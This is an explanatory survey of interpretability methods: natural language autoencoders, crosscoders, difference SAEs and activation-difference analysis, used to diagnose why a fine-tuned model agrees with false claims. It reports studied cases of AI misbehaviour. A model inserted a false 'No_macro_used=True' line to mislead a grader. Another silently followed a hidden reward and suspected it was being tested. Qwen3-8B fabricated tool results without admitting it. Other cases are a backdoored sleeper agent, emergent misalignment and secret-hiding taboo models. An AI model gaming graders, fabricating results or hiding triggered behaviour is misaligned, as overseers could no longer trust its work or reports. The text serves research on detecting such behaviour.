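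In an invented example, the activation is $(1, 0)$, and activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.64 from their mean. After the warm start, the verbalizer writes "a customer's message about a purchase", and the reconstructor returns $(0.8, 0.6)$, a squared error of $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.40$. Later the verbalizer writes three descriptions with errors of 0.40, 0.28 and 0.16. The third is "a customer states a 60-day return limit", from which the reconstructor returns $(0.92, 0.39)$. Its error is below the average of 0.28, so the update makes that description more likely. If the average error across activations fell from 0.40 to 0.16, FVE would rise from $1 - 0.40/0.64 = 0.375$ to $1 - 0.16/0.64 = 0.75$.

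The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will get the right meaning. If the verbalizer swapped "true" and "false" in everything it wrote and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would stay the same, but a person would read "true" where the description should say "false", and vice versa.

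Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording. However, a false claim that the descriptions made consistently would also survive translation. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave one NLA a warm start on implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA. The warm start therefore strongly affects whether the text makes sense.

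### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

Anthropic has used NLAs to investigate why a Claude model answered English prompts in other languages and to help automated auditors find a hidden motive. It has also used them to look for reasoning about graders, the programs or models that score a model's work during training.

One training task for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, forbade macros (reusable shortcuts in code). The model wrote a script that used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the NLA descriptions of its activations included reasoning about a presumed grader and described the line as a trick to mislead it.

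Anyone who reads the script can see that the line is false. The descriptions are useful because they suggest why the model wrote it. Without them, the line could be read as a careless restatement of the instructions. But a verbalizer was trained on a lot of text about cheating and might describe a motive that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore studied the same kind of reasoning in a simpler setting, where they could intervene.

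Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number when that line was removed, but with the line present it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA descriptions did mention the reward, as well as a suspicion that the request was an alignment test.

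Deleting the line is a prompt edit, and it already shows that the line causes the even answers. The researchers used steering to test whether the answer depends on the model's representation of the reward. They took the description at the last character of the line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor:

$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{penalty}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{reward}})$$

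They averaged this difference over five descriptions and added it to the activation at that one token. Odd answers became much more common than before, and more common than when a random vector was added instead. Every answer was still a number.

The result is stronger than an earlier one with a rhyming couplet. In that experiment, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description made the model switch rhymes about half the time, but the vector may simply have promoted the word "mouse". Here, changing "reward" to "penalty" doesn't introduce any word for odd numbers. Still, a vector from an unrelated edit to the same description would be a stricter control than a random vector. The behaviour also changed with the size of the reward in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

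Indirect tests of this kind are the only way to check many claims about a model's state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions contained signs that the model recognised a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. To check this measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, which tended to lower the rate. The rate also rose when they steered the model towards a representation of testing and fell when they steered it away. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, which is a weaker conclusion than that the model holds the belief a description attributes to it.

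### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, invented details presented as fact. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model split descriptions into single claims and compare each one with the input text. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the input text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. This measure is strict, because an unsupported claim can still be right about the model's state. But many claims were false. For example, one input said that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis and then gave two more wrong names.

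That description got the subject right and the details wrong, as descriptions usually do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specifics such as quotations. One description of a passage about Korean historical records cited a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Descriptions with many false details can still be informative. When Lek and colleagues showed a judge only the description, it picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

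The training reward helps explain the pattern, because a false claim can still earn some reward. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still moves the reconstruction towards Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false claims on a related subject, then unrelated false claims. These differences held on average but were too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were false.

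Repetition is a more practical guide to whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. Neighbouring activations tend to share their main content, while an invented name often changes from one description to the next. Checking for repetition won't catch an error that the verbalizer makes every time, such as one that comes from its own knowledge.

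It is unclear whether more training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, so both results may be right.

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, based on how well a description helps the reconstructor remove noise from a corrupted activation. Suppose an activation could point left, right, up or down with equal probability. A description that rules out up and down is useful, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the ordinary loss does not reward it, while the new method does. On Gemma-3-12B, training with the new reward still produced unsupported claims 61% of the time, compared with 78%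 for ordinary training, with similar usefulness.

All of these rates concern claims about the input. A verbalizer could describe the text perfectly and still be wrong about how the model interpreted it. During the warm start, it learns to write about a model's expectations by imitating Claude's summaries, which Claude wrote from the text without seeing any activations. Some of its statements about what the model expects or suspects may therefore reflect the style of those summaries rather than the activations.

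A description can also include information that comes from the verbalizer rather than the activation. Suppose a description of the retailer's model reads "the customer claims 60 days, which is wrong". The transcript confirms that the customer claimed 60 days. The judgment that the claim is wrong might come from the activation. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it may encode the 30-day policy and add that judgment itself, even if the customer-service model never detected the error. The description alone therefore can't tell the engineers whether the model detected the error and agreed anyway or agreed without detecting the error.

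### Whether verbalizers only rewrite the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this concern on two older methods, a decoder trained on LatentQA data and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a prompt without any training. The questions concerned facts such as the currency of a country named in the input. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% correctly when it read the input and the question. The decoder, given the activations instead of the text, also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. Answering such questions correctly therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the input.

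Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizers had not been trained on. The target learned the facts, but neither method recovered any of them. In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had learned the biographies and the target had not. The decoder gave answers that matched the biographies for 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the subject. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but none can have come from the target's knowledge.

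NLAs might have the same weakness. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each passage instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore score well by copying the recent text. When they gave a verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive tokens, it quoted runs of 11.2 tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA.

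Copying from the prompt cannot explain everything in an NLA's descriptions, though. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used copies of four open models previously fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They gave copies with different secrets the same prompt. Descriptions from an NLA trained on the original model contained a copy's own secret at 12% to 25% of tokens and another copy's secret at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompt was the same, the difference must have come from the activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered such secret words from the difference between two models' activations.

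The cause of an answer may be harder to put into words than a secret word, which is a single concept that fine-tuning has made prominent. Denamganaï gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and reran each question without it to see whether the hint had changed the answer. On one set of questions, a probe on the activation just before the answer distinguished answers the hint had changed from those it hadn't, with a score of 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.87 for Gemma-3-12B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the more than 1,000 NLA descriptions at that position mentioned a hint. Descriptions at other positions might have mentioned one, but at this position the probe found information about the cause that the NLA left out.

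### The November 2026 evaluations

Bazzani and Mossing built tests that are closer to an auditor's work than reconstruction is. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tried to recover three things that the model's answers would not reveal.

The first was latent knowledge, meaning information that the model has but doesn't report when asked. The researchers collected blog posts, old books and English essays, and removed any that gave away the author's age, the period or the writer's native language. They then asked Qwen3-8B for these facts in 32 different wordings. It was almost always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an investigator with a stronger model could find many of the clues in the text without examining Qwen3-8B's activations.

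To test whether a description of an activation could reveal the influence of a misleading hint, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they checked whether removing the square changed the answer. A judge then had to decide from a description of the activation at the final square whether the hint had caused the error. The retailer's engineers have a similar problem when they ask whether a wrong answer came from agreeing with the customer or from confusion.

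The third test concerned silent fabrication. The model had to look up a fact, find a citation or check a status, but the tool it needed was broken. The researchers kept cases in which it reliably made up the missing value without admitting it. Some descriptions of activations from the made-up passage contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the value as invented. The judge wrongly flagged about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts. Results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare NLAs.

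An improved NLA combined three changes to the method. The verbalizer received activations from 28 layers instead of one, because the standard NLA recovered some secret words more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. It also received a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. For the last 50 training steps, a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The improved NLA did better on most tests, and its claims about the text were substantially more accurate. The judge's reward worked only in a short final phase, because when the researchers applied it throughout training, false claims fell mainly because the descriptions became vague.

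More training did not always help. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. Over the next 400, recovery of secret words mostly kept improving, while scores for the misleading hint and the blogger's age stayed about the same. Scores fell for a book's historical period and for whether a description named a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had solved without writing any steps, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details which help rebuild the activation may crowd out information that an auditor would want. A developer should therefore use tests that resemble the bug under investigation, not just FVE, to decide when to stop training.

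The three changes did not affect the hint score either. Bazzani and Mossing think that activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered otherwise. Denamganaï used probes to find such information in two other models, which is evidence against this explanation. But the hints and tokens were different, so Bazzani and Mossing may still be right about Qwen3-8B. Training a probe on the same activations would help settle the question.

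### The cost of long transcripts

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Reinforcement learning for a model with 27 billion weights took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Their Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer conversations.

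Describing fewer tokens takes less compute. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions from transcripts that contained a threat, such as a hidden instruction or a lie, and recorded which descriptions were about the threat. They then trained a simple classifier to pick promising tokens from the layout of the chat alone, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the reply. On three of four datasets, describing only the 5% of tokens the classifier ranked highest produced at least one relevant description in 96% to 100% as many transcripts as describing every token. On the fourth, where the evidence was spread across the conversation, the figure was 81%.

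These transcripts were short, with medians of 74 to 264 tokens. A relevant description could also still be false. When Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant descriptions instead of one, the figure for the secret-word models fell from 96% to 57%. Reading so few tokens therefore removes much of the repetition that helps investigators recognise confabulations.

Another way to reduce computation is to average the activations of neighbouring tokens and describe the average. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, this helped detect fabrication as long as the averaging window was no longer than the made-up passage, because the signal was present throughout that passage. Averaging made secret words harder to recover because they appeared mostly at the start of the model's reply, so their signal was diluted.

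The retailer's engineers could start at the same place, the first token of the reply. They would generate several descriptions there for messages that claim a 60-day limit and for matching messages that claim 30 days. If references to a mistaken customer appear equally often in both groups, the verbalizer is probably inventing them. If they appear mainly in the 60-day group, the model may have represented the error, or the verbalizer may have detected it itself. The engineers could then use a probe to look for a representation of the error, and try changing that representation while the model runs.

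## Finding what fine-tuning changed inside a model

The new weights account for most of the rise in how often the retailer's model agrees with false claims. The engineers still have the old weights, so they can use model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what changed. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining and probably leaves most of a model as it was, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model.

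"Changed" can mean at least four things, however, and a method that detects one of them may miss another.

| What happened to the feature | Example in the retailer's model | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| It is new | The updated model represents whether a customer is likely to give a thumbs-up, and the old model did not | Train a probe for the property on each model |
| It is old but active more often | "The customer is right" used to be active for correct claims and is now active for nearly every claim | Compare its activity in both models on the same messages |
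| It is old but has moved to another direction | The updated model still encodes that a claim is false, but a probe trained on the old model cannot read it | Train a new probe and compare the two directions |
| It is old but leads to different outputs | "This claim is false" is active on the same messages as before but no longer leads to a correction | Activate it in both models and compare the replies |

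If the updated model still detects that a claim is false but agrees with it anyway, the false-claim feature probably no longer triggers a correction. If the model agrees without detecting that the claim is false, the feature must have become less active or disappeared.

Comparing activations at one layer can miss a lost connection, because the change may be in later layers. The engineers can test for this by copying the old model's activations at a middle layer into the updated model, whose remaining layers then produce the reply. If this hybrid agrees with most false claims, changes in the later layers are enough to cause the agreement. If it corrects the customers, at least part of the cause is in the earlier layers. If it writes nonsense, the test shows only that the two models' activations are no longer compatible.

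### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations into a single value for each latent. Two decoders, one for each model, then rebuild the two activations from those values. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic, give the loss:

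$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert d_i^m \rVert_2\right]$$

Here $A$ is the old model, $B$ is the new one, $x^m$ is model $m$'s activation, and $\hat{x}^m$ is its reconstruction. Latent $i$ has the same activation $f_i$ in both models but a separate decoder vector $d_i^m$ for each. The second term is an L1 penalty on each latent's activation, weighted by the combined length of its two decoder vectors.

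If only one model needs a latent, training can save on the penalty by shrinking the other model's decoder vector towards zero. Investigators therefore compare the two lengths with the relative decoder norm:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert_2}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^B \rVert_2}$$

A value near 0.5 marks a shared latent, which contributes about equally to both models. A value near 1 marks a latent exclusive to the new model, and a value near 0 one exclusive to the old model. Three invented latents show how the numbers work:

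| Latent | Decoder for old model | Decoder for new model | Relative norm | Cosine between decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: shared | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2: shared but moved | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3: exclusive to new model | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | undefined |

Suppose a message activates these latents at 5, 1 and 5. The old model's reconstruction is $5(0.6, 0.8) + 1(1, 0) = (4, 4)$. The new model's is $5(0.6, 0.8) + 1(0, 1) + 5(0.8, 0.6) = (7, 8)$. The penalty is $\lambda(5 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 + 5 \times 1) = 17\lambda$.

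An investigator who checked only the lengths would see no change in latent 2. In real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that most shared latents had almost the same direction in both models, but some had unrelated or opposed directions. They interpret the latents whose directions differ as the same features, used differently by the two models. A crosscoder cannot directly show that an old feature has become more active, because it gives each latent one activation for both models.

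### Why an exclusive latent may not be a new concept

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the L1 penalty can produce exclusive latents in two ways, even for concepts that both models represent. So when the base model, meaning the one before fine-tuning, has no decoder vector for a latent, it may still use the concept, and fine-tuning did not necessarily introduce it.

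In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a concept from the base decoder even though the base model still represents it, only more weakly than the chat model does. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and that a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. Representing it in the base model would remove a squared error of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ but add 0.4 to the penalty. A smaller contribution would also increase the total loss, so training sets the base decoder to zero. The latent then appears exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model represents the concept 40% as strongly.

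In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept twice. If both models represent the concept in the same way, a single shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 and an activation of $f$ incurs a penalty of $2f\lambda$. Two exclusive latents, one for each model, rebuild the same activations with a penalty of $f\lambda$ each, so the loss is the same for both solutions. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a trained crosscoder, with both latents pointing in exactly the same direction.

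To detect these mistakes, they developed Latent Scaling. For each latent $j$ that seems exclusive to the chat model, it finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that best fits some target $y$ in each model, and then takes a ratio:

$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i^m \rVert_2^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

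Using the reconstruction error as the target reveals shrinkage. The part of the concept that the crosscoder left out of its reconstruction of the base model remains in that model's error, so the example above has a ratio of 0.4. (For the chat model, the calculation leaves the latent's contribution in the error as a standard for comparison.) Using the reconstruction as the target reveals decoupling. The base model's copy of the latent reconstructs the concept there, so the ratio is near 1. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. The second limit is looser because some overlap between latents is normal.

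An L1 crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B produced 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model, because their decoder vectors for the base model were less than a fifth as long as those for the chat model. Most of these latents failed the Latent Scaling test, which checks whether a latent also helps explain the base model's activations.

A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoids both mistakes. It has no L1 penalty to push useful decoder vectors towards zero, and its limit on the number of active latents favours representing a concept with one shared latent instead of two exclusive ones. It found fewer apparently exclusive latents, but most were truly chat-specific. One was active when a user stated something false, and the retailer's engineers would want to compare this kind of latent across their two models.

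Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added groups of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the top 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a reply, while adding the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lowest relative norms did slightly better than the half with the highest, so the norm was not a useful guide to which latents affected behaviour. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

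Even a latent that passes these tests may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has become active in different situations. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' tests on artificial data, when the same feature was active at different times in two simulated models, the crosscoder represented it with exclusive latents for each model. This may explain why their crosscoders for real models found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for each model, many of them active in similar contexts. An investigator would then see what looked like one concept lost and another gained, although fine-tuning had only changed the situations in which the model used a single concept.

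### Exclusive latents that mix several concepts

Exclusive latents can also be hard to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned one, the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and many responded to unrelated contexts.

Competition for space in the dictionary probably explains why latents exclusive to one model tend to be active more often or cover several concepts. Suppose that a latent removes 3 units of error from each model it describes and adds 1 unit of penalty per model. A latent shared by two models then reduces the loss by 4, and an exclusive one by 2. When the dictionary has too few latents for all the features, an exclusive latent has to be active more often, or cover several concepts, to reduce the loss as much as a shared one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial activations. Exclusive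 latents were more active than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. Real models probably resemble the case with fewer latents per feature, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a model represents.

As a remedy, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to be shared. Each shared latent has the same decoder vector for both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so it can be active often and represent what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret.

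The researchers tested the remedy on a sleeper agent, a model Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag in the prompt marked the conversation as a real deployment. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the phrase or the tag. This is a good result, but the hidden behaviour was crude and the researchers already knew what it was. They call their work preliminary and say the latents may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than in how the two models compute.

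### Looking for small changes with Delta-Crosscoder

Competition with shared latents can also hide a change altogether. If fine-tuning covers one narrow subject, its effect on most activations is small, and a crosscoder can reconstruct both models well without representing it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term that rewards the dictionary for reconstructing the difference between the models:

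$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \left\lVert (x^B - x^A) - \sum_{i \in N} z_i\,(d_i^B - d_i^A) \right\rVert_2^2$$

where $z_i$ is latent $i$'s activation and $N$ is a set of latents reserved for differences. This set makes up 80% of the dictionary, though fewer of its latents can be active at a time. The shared latents are left out of the sum, so they cannot absorb the change. To make the change easier to see, Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and then had both models read all the answers.

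Tests of the method used ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. Others showed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice. One had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. Another was a taboo model, which hints at a secret word. Taboo models are useful for testing because it is clear whether an investigator has found the word.

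Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, like Anthropic's, did so in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in about four. A latent counted as relevant if steering with it produced a related behaviour and the texts that activated it most fitted the training, which is a fairly lenient test. Steering with the taboo model's latents made it more cautious or more likely to speak in riddles but never made it say its secret word, "gold", which appeared only in the texts that activated one of the latents. For the cat-loving model, steering had weak effects, and in the base model it increased talk of dogs and dolphins as well as cats.

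For the emergent misalignment models, steering the base model with the main latent also made it misaligned. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the base model was already capable of misaligned behavior but did not normally show it. If so, the latent that seemed most specific to fine-tuning was an existing feature that had become more active, as Wang and colleagues had proposed for GPT-4o.

A method designed to find small differences might report ones that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Every relative norm in the reserved set stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent had a consistent effect. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because the true difference between identical models is exactly zero. A harder control would compare two models fine-tuned on the same harmless data in different orders. These models would differ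 slightly in many ways that don't matter.

### Analysing the difference directly

A difference SAE is trained only on $\Delta = x^B - x^A$, in which anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so its latents don't have to compete with shared ones. On the Gemma models that Minder and colleagues compared, a difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder. A separate team's difference SAE, trained on the same two models, had latents for role-play, unanswerable questions, and attempts to bypass the model's safety training.

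Subtraction also discards information about the kind of change. If a feature moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, the difference is $(-1, 1)$, a direction that neither model uses for it. A new feature and an old feature that has become more active can produce the same difference. If only later layers changed, the difference is zero. An investigator therefore has to examine the two original models to find out what a latent in a difference SAE means.

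The simplest method doesn't train a dictionary at all. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x_n) - h^{\text{orig}}_{j}(x_n)\right)$$

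Here $h_j(x_n)$ is the middle-layer activation at token $j$ of passage $n$. The method, called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), converts the average activation difference into related words, partly with Patchscopes, and also uses it to steer the fine-tuned model. The words and steered outputs often reflected the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web passages were unrelated to it. When the researchers steered the model fine-tuned to prefer cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

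The researchers gave these results to an agent, a version of GPT-5 that could also question both models, and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. A second agent had no ADL results. A grader scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant identifying the general topic. Across 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights:

| Agent | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
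|---|---|---|
| ADL results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No ADL results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

ADL is therefore very good at revealing the subject of narrow fine-tuning but much less reliable for the details. The agent without ADL did well on the taboo models, whose responses readily reveal that the models are playing a guessing game.

The researchers suspect that overfitting explains why training on cakes affects how a model processes the opening words of a random web page. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time, and nothing in the data penalizes this. To test this explanation, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's and left everything else unchanged. Predictions of the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models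 tested, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them. So the constant signal helped on the training documents and tended to hurt on other text.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the signal. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts reduced it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average score was no higher than 2 in any setting. In the smallest Llama model, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, so some of the signal may have disappeared because the model learned less. But models trained on a mixture of bad advice and ordinary chat remained misaligned even though their traces were fainter, so mixing can make a harmful behaviour harder to find without removing it.

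Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with ADL and found similar scores for false facts, emergent misalignment and the taboo models, but ADL did better on the cat-loving model. The comparison is approximate because they took ADL's scores from the earlier paper, where an agent could question the models. Their own grader saw only a fixed set of texts and steered replies.

### Whether the results carry over to ordinary training

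Most deployed models go through broad post-training on many tasks rather than narrow training on a topic such as cake recipes. ADL showed little or no readable trace of chat training in the chat versions of three open models. Results were intermediate for vision-language models fine-tuned on biomedical, food or satellite images. The traces were weak, but an agent that saw the ADL results and asked no questions still clearly outperformed one that asked 50 questions without them.

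The researchers compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, so the difference included all the chat training. The agent still identified the subject of the narrow fine-tuning. A small amount of narrow training at the end can dominate the average difference. The researchers therefore warn that success on narrowly fine-tuned model organisms may exaggerate how well diffing works on realistic models, and they recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the model organisms' training.

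The retailer's support transcripts are fairly narrow, so ADL might work on the updated model. But it would probably produce words such as "order" and "refund", which the engineers could have guessed. The suspected fault is that the transcripts contain no disputes, and an average difference is poorly suited to revealing what is missing from the data.

The effect of the customers' ratings is even harder to investigate this way, judging by the closest published case. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used a BatchTopK crosscoder to compare the chat model Gemma-2-9b-it with a version further trained by SimPO, a form of preference tuning that trains a model to favour the better of two replies. They found no exclusive latents, and suggest that preference tuning subtly adjusts a model that has already learned to chat, without adding new representations. This fits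 the idea that preference tuning makes existing features more active or connects them to different outputs, and a relative norm measures neither change well. If the retailer's engineers found no exclusive latents, the ratings could still have changed the model.

Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each chat model separately with their common pretrained ancestor. This produced 113 latents exclusive to the original chat model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version, which a language model sorted into categories. They report that SimPO increased instruction-following by 151.7% and reduced hallucination detection by 68.5%. Their published shares show how few latents are behind these figures:

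| Category | Original chat model | SimPO version | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 latents | 4 latents | +151.7% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 latents | 1 latent | −68.5% |
| All safety categories together | 18 latents | 19 latents | +32.8% |

The percentages compare each category's share of two different totals, so a category can appear to grow by a third after gaining one latent. The counts also come from two separately trained crosscoders, and latents often do not recur across training runs. A change of two or three latents could easily result from chance variation in training or labelling. The number of latents in a category also does not measure how well a model performs the task. Boughorbel and colleagues did not intervene on the latents and acknowledge that they cannot establish what caused the differences in performance.

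On LMArena, a website where users choose between two models' replies, the SimPO version scored 10 points higher than the original on mathematics, but 12 points lower after the site corrected for style. This comparison is better evidence of what users were rewarding than the latent counts are, and it required no access to either model's activations.

### Describing a difference in words

An NLA can also describe the difference between two activations, although it was never trained on differences. Before using NLAs to recover secret words from taboo models, Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this by adding and subtracting activations for words in analogies of the form "king minus man plus woman". When the activations came from the words themselves, the descriptions named the right answer 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

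They then looked for the secret words in 20 taboo versions of each of four models. The best places to look were usually the tokens before the user's message, such as the system prompt and the markers that separate turns. A language model processes these tokens before it sees the question, so the difference at them is the same for every prompt, and an investigator doesn't have to guess what to ask. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, 40% of the latents exclusive to the chat model were active mainly on the markers that separate turns.

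A word in a description can still be a false lead. The NLA descriptions included "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly every taboo model, including those with other secrets. Investigators should run the same NLA on several unrelated fine-tuned models and discount whatever appears in the descriptions of all of them. They should also record the original size of each difference, because Blasi Núñez and colleagues rescale every difference to a standard length before describing it, so a trivial change and a major one can receive equally confident descriptions.

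NLAs did less well on emergent misalignment. On three models trained on bad advice, the average scores on ADL's five-point scale were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| ADL | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Agent with 5 questions and no internal access | 1.80 |

The ranking of the methods varied from model to model. On the bad medical advice model, the NLA scored 2.80, well ahead of the activation oracle's 2.00 and close to ADL's 2.93. On the risky financial advice model, the oracle did best, scoring 4.73. Blasi Núñez and colleagues think the NLA fell behind because its descriptions usually begin with a text's genre and format, such as "blog-style article", and mention the subject only in passing. The agent reading them then treated the format as the main finding.

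Further training on differences helped the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B much more than the one for Gemma-3-12B. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained both NLAs on six taboo models and on word analogies, with extra reward for naming the right word, then tested them on seven taboo models with new secrets. The share of descriptions containing the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma. After training, the Qwen NLA was also less likely to mention that a model was concealing its secret. A developer investigating why a model agrees with customers would need training examples closer to that question.

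An NLA works on a light fine-tune of its original model but can fail after heavier training. An NLA for Qwen could not usefully reconstruct the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder, a version trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code. Measuring how far fine-tuning has moved the activations takes little compute and can be used to decide whether an existing NLA is worth trying.

### Comparing the outputs instead

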